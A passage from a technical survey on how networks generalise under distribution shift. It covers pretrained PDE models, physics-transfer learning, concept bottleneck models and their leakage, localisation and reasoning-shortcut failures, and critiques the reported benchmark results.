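| New speed | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| New speed and complexity | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

Changing the speed did the most harm. For the wave equation, the damage was about 9 at both the slowest and the fastest speed. A wave moves about 0.6 pixels between frames at the slowest speed and 3.2 at the fastest, while training covered about 1.3 to 2.6. The physical law is the same at every speed and only the time between frames changes, so a network that had learned the wave equation could work out the interval from the five input frames and adjust. The tested networks seem to have learned something closer to how a picture usually changes from one frame to the next.

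The damage figures are averages of ratios, so equations that are easy under the training conditions dominate them. An increase in error from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as damage of 9, while one from 0.40 to 0.50 counts as 1.25. With the simpler data, the average damage was 4.33, but the average error at new speeds was only 1.8 times the average error in training.

The same caution applies to comparing network sizes. At a new speed, the average damage was 3.24 for networks trained from scratch, 4.22 for small pretrained ones and 6.28 for large pretrained ones. The large networks didn't necessarily make larger errors. For example, if pretraining halves the training error from 0.10 to 0.05 and lowers the error at a new speed from 0.32 to 0.31, the damage rises from 3.2 to 6.2 even though both errors fall.

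A comparison of actual errors avoids this problem. Chu and colleagues compared medium-sized networks with and without pretraining, and pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and equation. On average, it increased the error by 2.3 per cent, because the Poseidon architecture's error roughly tripled on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population. Without that case, pretraining would have reduced errors by about 2.7 per cent on average. So pretraining helped more often than it hurt, but it did not teach the networks a prior about physics that was useful in general.

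### From cheap calculations to expensive ones

Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Physics-Transfer Learning*, cite this benchmark as evidence that larger datasets and models aren't enough. They propose training on approximate calculations that need little compute, then predicting the results of accurate ones that need much more, without any labels from the accurate calculations. Calculations of intermediate accuracy serve as checks along the way. They report an $R^2$ above 0.96 for a property of molecules and 0.99 for the resistance of metal crystals to sliding. Their networks are small and were not pretrained on other equations.

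The molecular property is the oscillator strength, which determines how strongly a molecule absorbs light of a certain colour. It follows the formula

$$f \propto \Delta E\,|\boldsymbol{\mu}|^2,$$

where $\Delta E$ is the energy of the transition between two electronic states and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ its dipole moment. The network receives $\Delta E$ and the three components of $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ as inputs, and in the final test these inputs come from the expensive calculation. Anyone who has them can compute the answer with a few multiplications. The network therefore avoids none of the expensive work, and its success shows mainly that it learned an approximation to a formula that holds at every level of accuracy.

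The sliding example has a similar weakness. Its inputs include the height and spacing of the energy barriers that atoms must cross. If a single atom sits in the energy landscape $V_0\cos(2\pi u/b)$, where $u$ is its position, the force needed to move it is $2\pi V_0/b$, so the inputs already come close to determining the answer. When Zhao and Xu replaced these inputs with properties of the crystal at rest, the $R^2$ fell from 0.99 to 0.84. This is good evidence for choosing physically relevant inputs but weaker evidence of transfer, because the second network lacked information that the first one had. The test did include two metals, iridium and rhodium, whose properties lay outside the training range, so it involved some extrapolation.

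Zhao and Xu also propose an indicator that should warn of failure before anyone has labels from the expensive calculation:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d(Y_{\text{cheap}}, Y_{\text{middle}}) - d(Z_{\text{cheap}}, Z_{\text{middle}})\big]^2.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two distributions, $Y$ stands for the labels, $Z$ for the network's internal representation of the inputs, and "middle" for a calculation of intermediate accuracy. In Zhao and Xu's experiments, $\lambda$ rose when they gave the network the wrong physical inputs. But $\lambda$ compares whole distributions and ignores which label belongs to which input. Suppose half the inputs have the label 0 and half have 1, and the intermediate calculation swaps all the labels. The distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels each stay the same, so $\lambda$ is zero, although a network that was perfect on the quick calculation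 would be wrong every time. Zhao and Xu also check individual predictions against the intermediate labels, which would reveal the failure.

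## Human concepts as training targets

A birdwatcher who identifies a cuckoo can usually name the features they used, such as bill colour or tail pattern. Designers can ask people to label these concepts in the training photographs and then train a network to predict them along with the species. The labels pass on part of an expert's knowledge without anyone having to write an equation or a simulator.

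### Why a shared property acts as a prior

Suppose a collection contains 200 equally common species, each always photographed against its own kind of background. A network can then name the species from the background alone. Suppose the network must also predict whether the wings are black, as they are in 50 of the species. A single feature that detects black wings works for all 50, whereas a network that relies on backgrounds has to learn which 50 backgrounds go with black wings. A forest path, for example, has a correlation of 1 with the one black-winged species photographed there, but only 0.12 with black wings.

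Training on concepts therefore favours features that many classes share over features tied to one class, but a network can still learn the second kind. If all birds of a species have the same wing colour, a background that predicts the species predicts the wing colour equally well, and a large network could learn which concepts go with each background. It would then predict every concept correctly in training and make mistakes when the backgrounds changed.

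The prior is that the label depends on the chosen concepts, and that it does so in the same way in the new conditions. This is often reasonable for birds, because a bird's bill and wings still identify it in a coffee shop.

### A bottleneck and three ways to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which the concepts are the only route from the image to the label. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit for each of $k$ concepts. If $g$ is the part of the network before that layer and $f$ the part after it, then

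$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The route is a hard constraint, because $f$ never receives the image. What the $k$ numbers mean is only a soft constraint, which training encourages by comparing them with human labels $c$. With $L_Y$ as the loss for the label and $L_C$ as the loss summed over the concepts, there are three ways to train the two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independent:}\quad & \min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)\\
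\text{sequential:}\quad & \min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big), \quad\text{then}\quad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big)\\
\text{joint:}\quad & \min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x_i), c_i\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

In the independent scheme, $f$ learns from the true concepts, while in the sequential scheme it learns from the predicted ones and can adapt to their errors. Joint training also lets the concept predictions change to improve label prediction. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ approaches infinity, it becomes the sequential one.

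Adapting to errors helps only while the errors stay the same. Suppose a detector for red wings gives red-winged birds a score of 0.4 and other birds 0.1. An independently trained $f$ with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss every red wing, whereas a sequentially trained $f$ could learn a cut-off of 0.25 and classify every bird correctly. If brighter light then adds 0.2 to every score, red-winged birds get 0.6 and the others 0.3, so the 0.25 cut-off mistakes all the other birds for red-winged ones, while the 0.5 cut-off classifies every bird correctly.

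A looser method keeps the ordinary classifier and adds concept prediction as a second output. This is called multitask training, and its loss is

$$L_Y\big(h(x), y\big) + \lambda\,L_C\big(g(x), c\big),$$

where $h$ and $g$ share most of their layers. The concept loss still shapes the shared features, but $h$ can use anything else those features contain, including the background. On the other hand, $h$ can still tell apart two species that have every listed concept in common, which a bottleneck with accurate concepts can't do.

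When test conditions matched training conditions, the looser method, multitask training, did slightly better. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, the multitask network misidentified 16.2 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network, 19.9 per cent for the joint bottleneck and about 24 per cent for the other two bottlenecks. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, though, a sequential bottleneck needed only a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

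Koh and colleagues sketch why concept labels can replace examples. They assume a linear task with $d$ input numbers, $k$ concepts, and noise variances $\sigma_Y^2$ in the label and $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts. Excess error is the part of the error that better training could remove. With many examples, they show that

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the ordinary model}} \le 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}.$$

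With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. This assumes the concepts are sufficient and the test cases come from the training distribution.

### TravelingBirds

To test the models under changed conditions, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In this dataset, TravelingBirds, each species had its own randomly chosen category of place during training. For testing, they shuffled the places, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might appear in a coffee shop. The table compares error rates on these test images with those on the original photographs.

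| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottlenecks lost some accuracy on the original photographs but made about 14 percentage points fewer errors on the shuffled backgrounds. The training scheme hardly mattered. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that several species share each concept, so it appears against several backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them.

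The bottlenecks still misclassified nearly half the birds. Their concept error of 7.2 per cent means about eight mistakes per bird across 112 attributes, up from about four on the original photographs. The networks' ability to recognise the concepts therefore carried over only partly to the new backgrounds. Some of the extra mistakes may also come from the cutting and pasting.

Koh and colleagues didn't report results for a multitask network on TravelingBirds. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the concept labels and how much from forcing the network to base its decision only on the concepts. They also wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, because the benefit depends on both the concepts and the shift. If the list had included "standing on a path", the bottleneck would have passed the misleading background to the classifier.

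### Coloured backgrounds, blonde hair and blur

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, ran a related test with plain coloured backgrounds. Each bird species had its own colour, which appeared behind 80 per cent of its training photographs but 30 per cent of its photographs in the shifted test. They also trained networks to classify faces as male or female using data in which blonde hair was associated with women, then tested them on data with more blonde men. In a third test, they applied seven corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary bird photographs.

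Their own model adds two things to a joint bottleneck. One is an extra output that predicts the species directly during training, so the shared features receive a signal about the species as well as the concepts. The final prediction still uses only the concepts. The other is a loss that makes the internal features of two images similar if they share a concept and unrelated if they don't. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

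| Model | Birds, training colours | Birds, changed colours | Faces, as in training | Faces, more blonde men | Birds, average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.9 | 27.7 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 63.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 61.8 |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6 | 32.9 | 94.7 | 80.1 | 63.4 |
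| Their model with both additions | 85.8 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 64.9 |

The bird results only modestly support Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's conclusion that concept-based models generalise better to data outside the training distribution. A classifier that used colour alone, and could tell all 200 colours apart, would score about 80 per cent with the training colours and about 30 per cent with the changed ones. With the changed colours, the ordinary network scored 27.7 per cent and the three standard bottlenecks scored 31 to 33 per cent, all close to the colour-only score. Differences of three points are also hardly larger than the reported spread of two to three points.

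The independent and sequential bottlenecks brought no gain on faces, possibly because hair colour is a property people would name. If it is on the list of concepts, a bottleneck passes it on like any other concept.

The standard bottlenecks didn't help against corrupted images either. Similarly, the outline-trained networks preferred shape but didn't cope better with noise. Blur makes wing colour and bill shape harder to recognise, so a network that relies on them isn't especially robust to blur.

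The concept labels can also carry a spurious correlation. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added noise to them, varying its strength by which group of 20 species the bird belonged to. Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 69.7 per cent for the independent bottleneck and from 80.1 to 71.0 for the joint one. Their own model lost the most, falling from 84.1 to 72.7, but remained the most accurate.

### Concepts from vision-language models

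All these experiments need people to label every concept, which is expensive. Most newer bottlenecks instead use a vision-language model such as CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP turns both a photograph and a phrase such as "webbed feet" into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists is the concept score.

Similarity is a weaker signal than a human label. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, note that CLIP's scores for a concept may run only from about 0.1 to 0.3 across a dataset, so it is hard to tell whether a score is high. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, argue that high similarity doesn't guarantee that the concept is in the scene, especially for properties such as whether a door is open. For their robots, they had a vision-language model answer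 yes or no for each concept in each training image, then trained a small concept layer on the answers.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether such bottlenecks hold up in new conditions. If $\phi(x)$ is the pretrained model's description of the image, and each row of $C$ is the direction that represents one concept, then the class scores are

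$$W C\,\phi(x) + b.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $C$ gives a single matrix, so this bottleneck is still a linear classifier on the pretrained features. The concepts only limit which directions it can use. If "beach" is one of the concepts, the classifier can rely on beaches.

The table shows accuracy before and after a shift, averaged over the classes. The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, with misleading backgrounds in the test set. MetaShift contains natural photographs in which the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. "Zero-shot" means classifying an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on the task. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the same features.

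| Classifier | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.6 → 61.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 77.7 → 84.6 |
| Linear probe | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 92.1 → 93.7 |
| Bottleneck, general list of concepts | 97.8 → 32.0 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 89.1 → 89.7 |
| Bottleneck, concepts learned from the data | 98.8 → 45.0 | 97.2 → 90.5 | 97.0 → 95.0 |
| Bottleneck, concepts suggested by GPT-3 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 |

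On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had learned to rely on the background, even more than the linear probe had. On MetaShift, they beat the linear probe by 3 to 10 points. The same kind of bottleneck can therefore reduce the damage from one misleading background and increase it for another. The zero-shot classifier performed best on both datasets. It wasn't trained on either training set, so it couldn't learn the spurious correlations in them.

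### Three ways a bottleneck can fail

Choi and colleagues distinguish three failures, each in a different part of the model. They write $P_{\text{con}}$ for the distribution of concept scores and $P_{\text{pred}}$ for the distribution of predictions, with $s$ for the training conditions and $t$ for the new ones.

**Unstable concept scores.** Noise or blur doesn't change what a picture shows, so it shouldn't change the concept scores. In this failure, the scores change anyway ($P_{\text{con}}^t \neq P_{\text{con}}^s$). For example, a blurred photograph of a duck might get a low score for "webbed feet".

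**An unstable final classifier.** Some shifts change which concepts are present, as when a duck appears in a forest. The score for "water" should then fall, but the answer should remain "waterbird". The failure, $P_{\text{pred}}^t \neq P_{\text{pred}}^s$, happens if the classifier gave "water" too much weight.

When the needed concepts are missing, no classifier on the existing concept scores could give consistent predictions in both conditions. For example, if the only concepts are "water" and "trees", neither describes the bird, so changing the classifier's weights can't help.

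These definitions compare whole distributions. A classifier that always answers "landbird" has the same distribution of predictions in every condition, so any list of concepts would count as complete. The definition is therefore useful only if the classifier must also be accurate. Swapping the predictions for half the ducks and half the sparrows would also go undetected if the totals stayed the same.

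The distinction helps in choosing a repair. Choi and colleagues adapt a deployed bottleneck using unlabelled images from the new conditions. They move the concept directions so that the concept scores resemble those from training, then refit the final layer, then add new concept directions. With noise and blur, moving the directions produced most of the improvement, and it worked better alone than with the other two steps. When the backgrounds changed, moving the directions had little effect, and refitting the final layer alone did about as well as the full method, or better.

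After adaptation, the three bottlenecks scored between 60.7 and 62.7 per cent on Waterbirds and between 93.7 and 93.9 per cent on MetaShift. The largest gain was on Waterbirds, where one bottleneck rose from 32.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing, to 60.7 per cent, which is somewhat better than guessing.

The adapted scores also lie within two points of the zero-shot ones, probably because of how the method trains the bottleneck. The new images have no labels, so it trains on the predictions of the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. This can worsen a bottleneck that was already better than both. The one with concepts learned from the data fell from 95.0 to 92.5 per cent on Camelyon17 and from 89.8 to 85.1 per cent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Much of the gain on changed backgrounds may therefore come from these two models rather than from the concepts.

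### Removing a spurious concept

A bottleneck also lets people repair a classifier without new images. If they can see that it relies on "lake", they can delete that concept. An ordinary network has no unit they could delete so easily.

Deleting a concept without retraining can leave the classifier badly calibrated. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is $1 \times \text{webbed feet} + 3 \times \text{lake}$, each concept is 0 or 1, and the cut-off is 1.5. Without the lake term, a duck scores 1 and a sparrow 0, so the model calls both landbirds. Retraining the final layer on the remaining concept would correct this by moving the cut-off to, say, 0.5. But if "sandy shore" is still on the list and appears with waterbirds in the training data, retraining can shift weight to it. People have to find every concept that carries the spurious feature, including those whose names don't reveal it.

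*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) combines the two steps and applies them to one bottleneck built on textual concepts and another whose concepts are typical image patches. The test sets include Waterbirds, MetaShift and skin-lesion images in which rulers, ink markings and patches are the spurious features.

Bénard and colleagues change the final layer to make such editing easier. Most bottlenecks multiply each concept score by a fixed weight, whereas theirs adds up a learned curve for each concept:

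$$\text{score for a class} = b + \sum_j f_j(s_j).$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of concept $j$, and the curve $f_j$ is typically flat at first, rises steeply once the concept is clearly present, and then flattens again. Removing a concept means setting its curve to zero. They tested such edits on the CIFAR-10, MetaShift and Waterbirds datasets. On CIFAR-10, they removed concepts that made no sense for the class, such as "feline" as evidence for a frog. The linear bottleneck had selected 13 such concepts, and their model had selected five. On Waterbirds, their model also did better than the linear one after edits.

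Even without edits, the curves improved accuracy under the Waterbirds shift when each class could use only a few concepts. With about three concepts per class, the curve model scored 69.2 per cent and the linear bottleneck 54.2. With about ten, they scored 70.4 and 67.8. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model, raised the curve model's score with three concepts to 74.2 per cent. The pretrained model and the form of the final layer both affected accuracy under this shift, although neither adds human knowledge about birds.

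### Concept signal and the speed of learning

Networks often pick up some concepts long before others. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, study this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a process $G$ turns a list of concept values $z$ into an image, they define the *concept signal* of concept $i$ as

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|,$$

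which measures how strongly the image changes when that concept changes.

Training that minimises squared error gains most from learning the concept that changes the pixels most. For example, a circle with a radius of 8 pixels on a black background covers about 201 pixels. Turning it from pure red to pure blue changes each pixel by 2 in squared colour distance, or 402 in total. Shrinking the radius to 4 turns about 151 red pixels black, a change of 151, so colour has the stronger signal. Muting the two colours to reddish purple and bluish purple can reduce the colour change to 16 while the size change is still about 78, which gives size the stronger signal.

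Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for a small blue one, which training had left out. They measured learning speed as one divided by the number of training steps a model needed to get a concept right in 80 per cent of these new images. Models learned colour faster when the colours contrasted more, and size faster when the sizes differed more.

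The imbalance also determined which mistakes the models made earlier in training. When size had the stronger signal, models asked for small blue circles at first drew images that resembled the small red ones from training. When colour was stronger, the images resembled the large blue ones. With enough further training, the models produced the new combination, but this took longer the more unequal the signals were. A model whose training stops early may therefore fail on new combinations that it would have learned to produce with more training.

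Some of that delay came from the model's difficulty in responding to the request. Park and colleagues could make the model produce the new combination by changing its internal activations well before ordinary requests worked. A test that uses only ordinary requests can therefore underestimate what the model has learned.

These results suggest why concept labels can help with photographs of birds. The background fills most of the frame and the bill covers only a few pixels, so the bill's signal in the image is weak. A loss term for bill shape adds a signal that doesn't depend on the bill's size. This is an extrapolation, though, because Park and colleagues' models received the concepts as input rather than having to predict them. Colour and size also varied separately in their training images, whereas the TravelingBirds training set always showed each species in its usual kind of place.

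### Explanations and similarity judgements

People can also explain why an answer is right, which identifies the relevant concept in each case. Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why!*, rewarded agents for choosing the odd one out among several objects, and also trained them to predict a short verbal explanation of why each choice was right or wrong. In one experiment, the correct object during training differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, a different object was the odd one out on each property. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape or colour tended to choose by that same property.

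This is multitask training without a bottleneck, so the agents did not have to use the explained property in their choices. The explanations still influenced how they generalised when the reward fitted several rules equally well. The case was favourable because relying on the explained property did not reduce the agents' reward in training. Where a spurious feature improves the training score, as surgical ink does for skin lesions, the reward would favour that feature over the explained property.

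Similarity judgements don't require people to name anything. A person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between a network's internal features for pictures $i$ and $j$, a common way to turn similarities into a predicted choice is

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

If a cat and a lynx have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 with a truck, the truck is the odd one out with a probability of 0.79. Training on many human choices pulls the features of the cat and the lynx together and pushes both away from the truck's features.

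In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate people's judgements of pictures, then used it to adjust the features of several large pretrained vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people about both fine and broad distinctions and were more robust in out-of-distribution tests. A teacher is needed because people can judge only a small fraction of the pictures required, but as with any distillation, its errors pass to the adjusted models.

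Similarity judgements contain broad but vague knowledge. A network can learn from them to group animals together and vehicles together, which holds in most new conditions. They are less likely to help with a specialised task. For example, people without medical training might group tissue images by the colour of the stain, which changes from one hospital to another.

### Stating the rule

A language model can also state the whole rule in words. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave models 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule, such as "at least two of these hold: the first attribute is high, the third is low or medium, the fourth is high". Each example listed seven or eight attributes, only some of which affected the label. The models then had to label new cases and, separately, state the rule.

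Four models from 2024 and early 2025 labelled 67 to 83 per cent of the new cases correctly. Applying the rules the models produced gave an accuracy of 50 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Those rules included nearly every attribute. A model can therefore label cases fairly well without being able to produce a rule that separates them, much as the orbit model predicted planets' positions without having learned Newton's law.

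Liu, Wan and Liu then fine-tuned a smaller model on rules of the form "at least $m$ of these conditions hold". One version learned only to state the rule, and the other also learned to label cases. They tested both versions on new rules of that form and on two forms absent from training: "all of these hold" and "at least one of these holds".

| Training | Labels correct, "at least $m$" | Rule correct, "at least $m$" | Labels correct, "all" | Rule correct, "all" | Labels correct, "at least one" | Rule correct, "at least one" |
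|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Stating the rule | 50% | 96% | 50% | 95% | 51% | 96% |
| Stating and labelling | 98% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% |

The transfer is less surprising than it looks, because both new forms lie at the ends of the scale on which the model trained. "All" means that $m$ equals the number of conditions, and "at least one" means that $m$ is 1. A rule of a different kind, such as "exactly one of these holds", would be a harder test.

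It is also unclear whether learning to state the rule improved the labelling. The version that did both was trained on labelling too, and it was not compared with a version trained on labelling alone. The version trained only to state rules suggests that it did not help, since it could state 96 per cent of the rules but labelled cases no better than a coin toss. Multitask training has the same weakness compared with a bottleneck, because a model can use a rule for one output without using it for the other. A program that applied the stated rule to each new case would fix this, since the label would then depend on the examples only through the rule.

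## When a network meets the concept signal without learning the concept

A video generator can avoid a penalty on changing acceleration by making the moving object vanish. Networks can also satisfy a concept signal in unintended ways, which are harder to notice because the outputs look right. A network may predict "black wings" correctly in every training photograph while its score also carries some information about the background, which is called *concept leakage*. It may also predict the wings correctly by using the head, which is a failure of *localisation*. If nobody labels the concepts, and training only checks whether a known rule applied to the predicted concepts gives the right answer, the network may learn a *reasoning shortcut*, in which every answer is right even though every concept is wrong.

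### Two scores that both mean "present"

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept. The network gives the first species a score of 0.91 and the second 0.93. A person reading these scores would correctly conclude that both birds have black wings. But a label predictor with a cut-off at 0.92 can identify the species from the same scores every time.

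Training both parts of a bottleneck jointly encourages the network to encode the label in small differences between concept scores. If each loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 have an average concept loss of 0.083, compared with 0.073 if both were 0.93. But with equal scores, the label predictor could only guess, and its loss would be 0.69. Using different scores therefore raises the concept loss by 0.01 and lowers the label loss by nearly 0.69.

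Suppose the score is 0.91 in forests and 0.93 on beaches, and the two species swap habitats. Both scores still mean "present", so concept accuracy stays at 100 per cent while every species prediction is wrong. The prior behind a bottleneck is that the label depends on the image only through the named concepts. This network violated that prior from the start and never learned it, even though its training accuracy was perfect for both the concept and the species.

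*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the exact scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the rounded concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. In the example, the rounded concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it removes this leak, but it also discards honest doubt, since 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) likewise traces leakage to unrounded scores, which preserve some of the structure of the original data.

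*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses another test. It takes the concepts least related to the label and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier identifies the label more accurately, the predicted scores must contain information about the label that the true values don't.

However, a low leakage figure can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottlenecks, reports an average leakage of information about the label of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.108 for the leakiest design and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

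### Tail colour without a tail

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether networks predict a concept from the part of the image that contains it. They began with artificial images of one, two, four or eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. One concept, for example, was "the left shape is a square". The shapes were independent of one another, so the rest of the image gave no clue about that shape.

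All the networks learned to identify every shape correctly. Raman and colleagues then left one shape untouched and searched for changes elsewhere in the image that would most alter that shape's concept score. On average, they could move the score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth affected the size of the change even when they held the number of weights constant. Neither penalising large weights nor training on such altered images brought the change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

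The researchers chose those changes to do the most damage, so they also tried blacking out part of each image. They used the artificial shapes, the bird photographs from the earlier bottleneck experiments, and everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, where the concepts are objects such as bowls. The table shows how much a concept's score changed on average when they hid the relevant part and when they hid an unrelated part. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, and a probabilistic bottleneck uses a probability distribution over such lists.

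| Model | Shapes: relevant / unrelated part | Birds: relevant / unrelated part | Everyday scenes: relevant / unrelated part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

For birds, hiding the part a concept describes affected the network's prediction of that concept hardly more than hiding a different part. In one example, the network still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had blacked out. They explain that it can infer the tail's colour from the head or body.

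The small score changes from hiding relevant parts are weaker evidence than they seem. A bird has few of the possible tail colours, so most tail-colour scores should be low whether or not the tail is visible. Hiding unrelated parts is more informative, because it shouldn't change the score at all.

Raman and colleagues suggest that newer designs with richer concept representations can reduce the problem. These designs resisted the deliberately chosen changes somewhat better, but on the shapes, the ordinary bottleneck separated relevant from unrelated parts far more clearly than either newer design.

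More varied training examples made a concept's score less sensitive to other differences between images. When the researchers compared images that agreed on one concept but differed in other ways, the largest change in that concept's score shrank as they included more of the available concept combinations in training. A network can't use body colour as a substitute for tail colour if the two vary independently in the training images.

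If black bodies and black tails always go together in training, the substitute works perfectly there but fails on a bird with a black body and a white tail. Of the four premises, the one that fails here is reach. Raman and colleagues measured changes in scores, not accuracy on such birds, so their results show that the network depends on the substitute but not how many errors this would cause.

Poor localisation may matter more than leakage when birds appear on unfamiliar backgrounds. In the TravelingBirds test, the independent bottleneck did no better than the joint one, even though its label predictor could not learn from information leaked through decimal values.

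### Wrong digits, right sum

Both failures described so far can occur even when people label every concept. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a network that recognises concepts with a program that applies a known rule to them. The network often learns without concept labels, only from whether the rule's result is right.

For example, a network might read two handwritten digits and pass them to a program that adds them. Suppose the training data contains only the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 4), both labelled 7. The network could learn to read 2 as 3, 5 as 4, 3 as 2 and 4 as 5. The program would then compute 3 + 4 for the first pair and 2 + 5 for the second. Both sums are 7, so the loss is zero. Given the new pair (2, 4), the network reads 3 and 5, and the program returns 8 instead of 6.

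The addition rule still holds for the new pair, and the system still applies it correctly, since 3 + 5 is 8. But the rule isn't relevant to the error, because adding correctly doesn't fix a misread digit.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed such shortcuts in general. Let $c$ be the true concepts, $\varphi$ the rule, and $\alpha$ a function that replaces the true concepts with others. A shortcut exists if some $\alpha$ changes the concepts but satisfies

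$$\varphi(\alpha(c)) = \varphi(c)$$

for every combination $c$ that occurs in training. In the digit example, this happens because many pairs have the same sum, training contains only two pairs, the loss checks only the sum, and nothing in the network ties the image of a 2 to the number 2. In a concept bottleneck that learns its final layer, the rule isn't fixed either, so the concepts and the rule can be wrong together. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes recent work on these joint shortcuts.

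### Counting the readings that remain

According to Marconato and Teso (2023) in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a shortcut can be an optimum of the loss, so longer training or a better optimiser won't necessarily remove it. Designers have to add information that distinguishes the intended concepts from the shortcuts.

In the digit example, the network can read a 2 as any number from 0 to 7, and that choice determines how it must read a 5. The same holds for 3 and 4. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 possible readings, of which one is correct. The table shows how many remain when designers add one more source of information.

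| Added to the sums of (2, 5) and (3, 4) | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 |
| A second network must redraw each digit from its concept | 48 |
| The first digit is never larger than the second | 16 |
| A label for the digit 2 | 8 |
| The sum of (2, 4) | 7 |
| The sums of (2, 4) and (2, 2) | 1 |
| Labels for the digits 2 and 3 | 1 |

Redrawing, or reconstruction, rules out readings that merge two digits, because a merged concept doesn't determine which digit the second network should draw. It doesn't rule out the swap, since that network can learn to draw a 2 whenever the concept is 3. Marconato and Teso discuss the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. As the table shows, a label for one digit can leave others undetermined.

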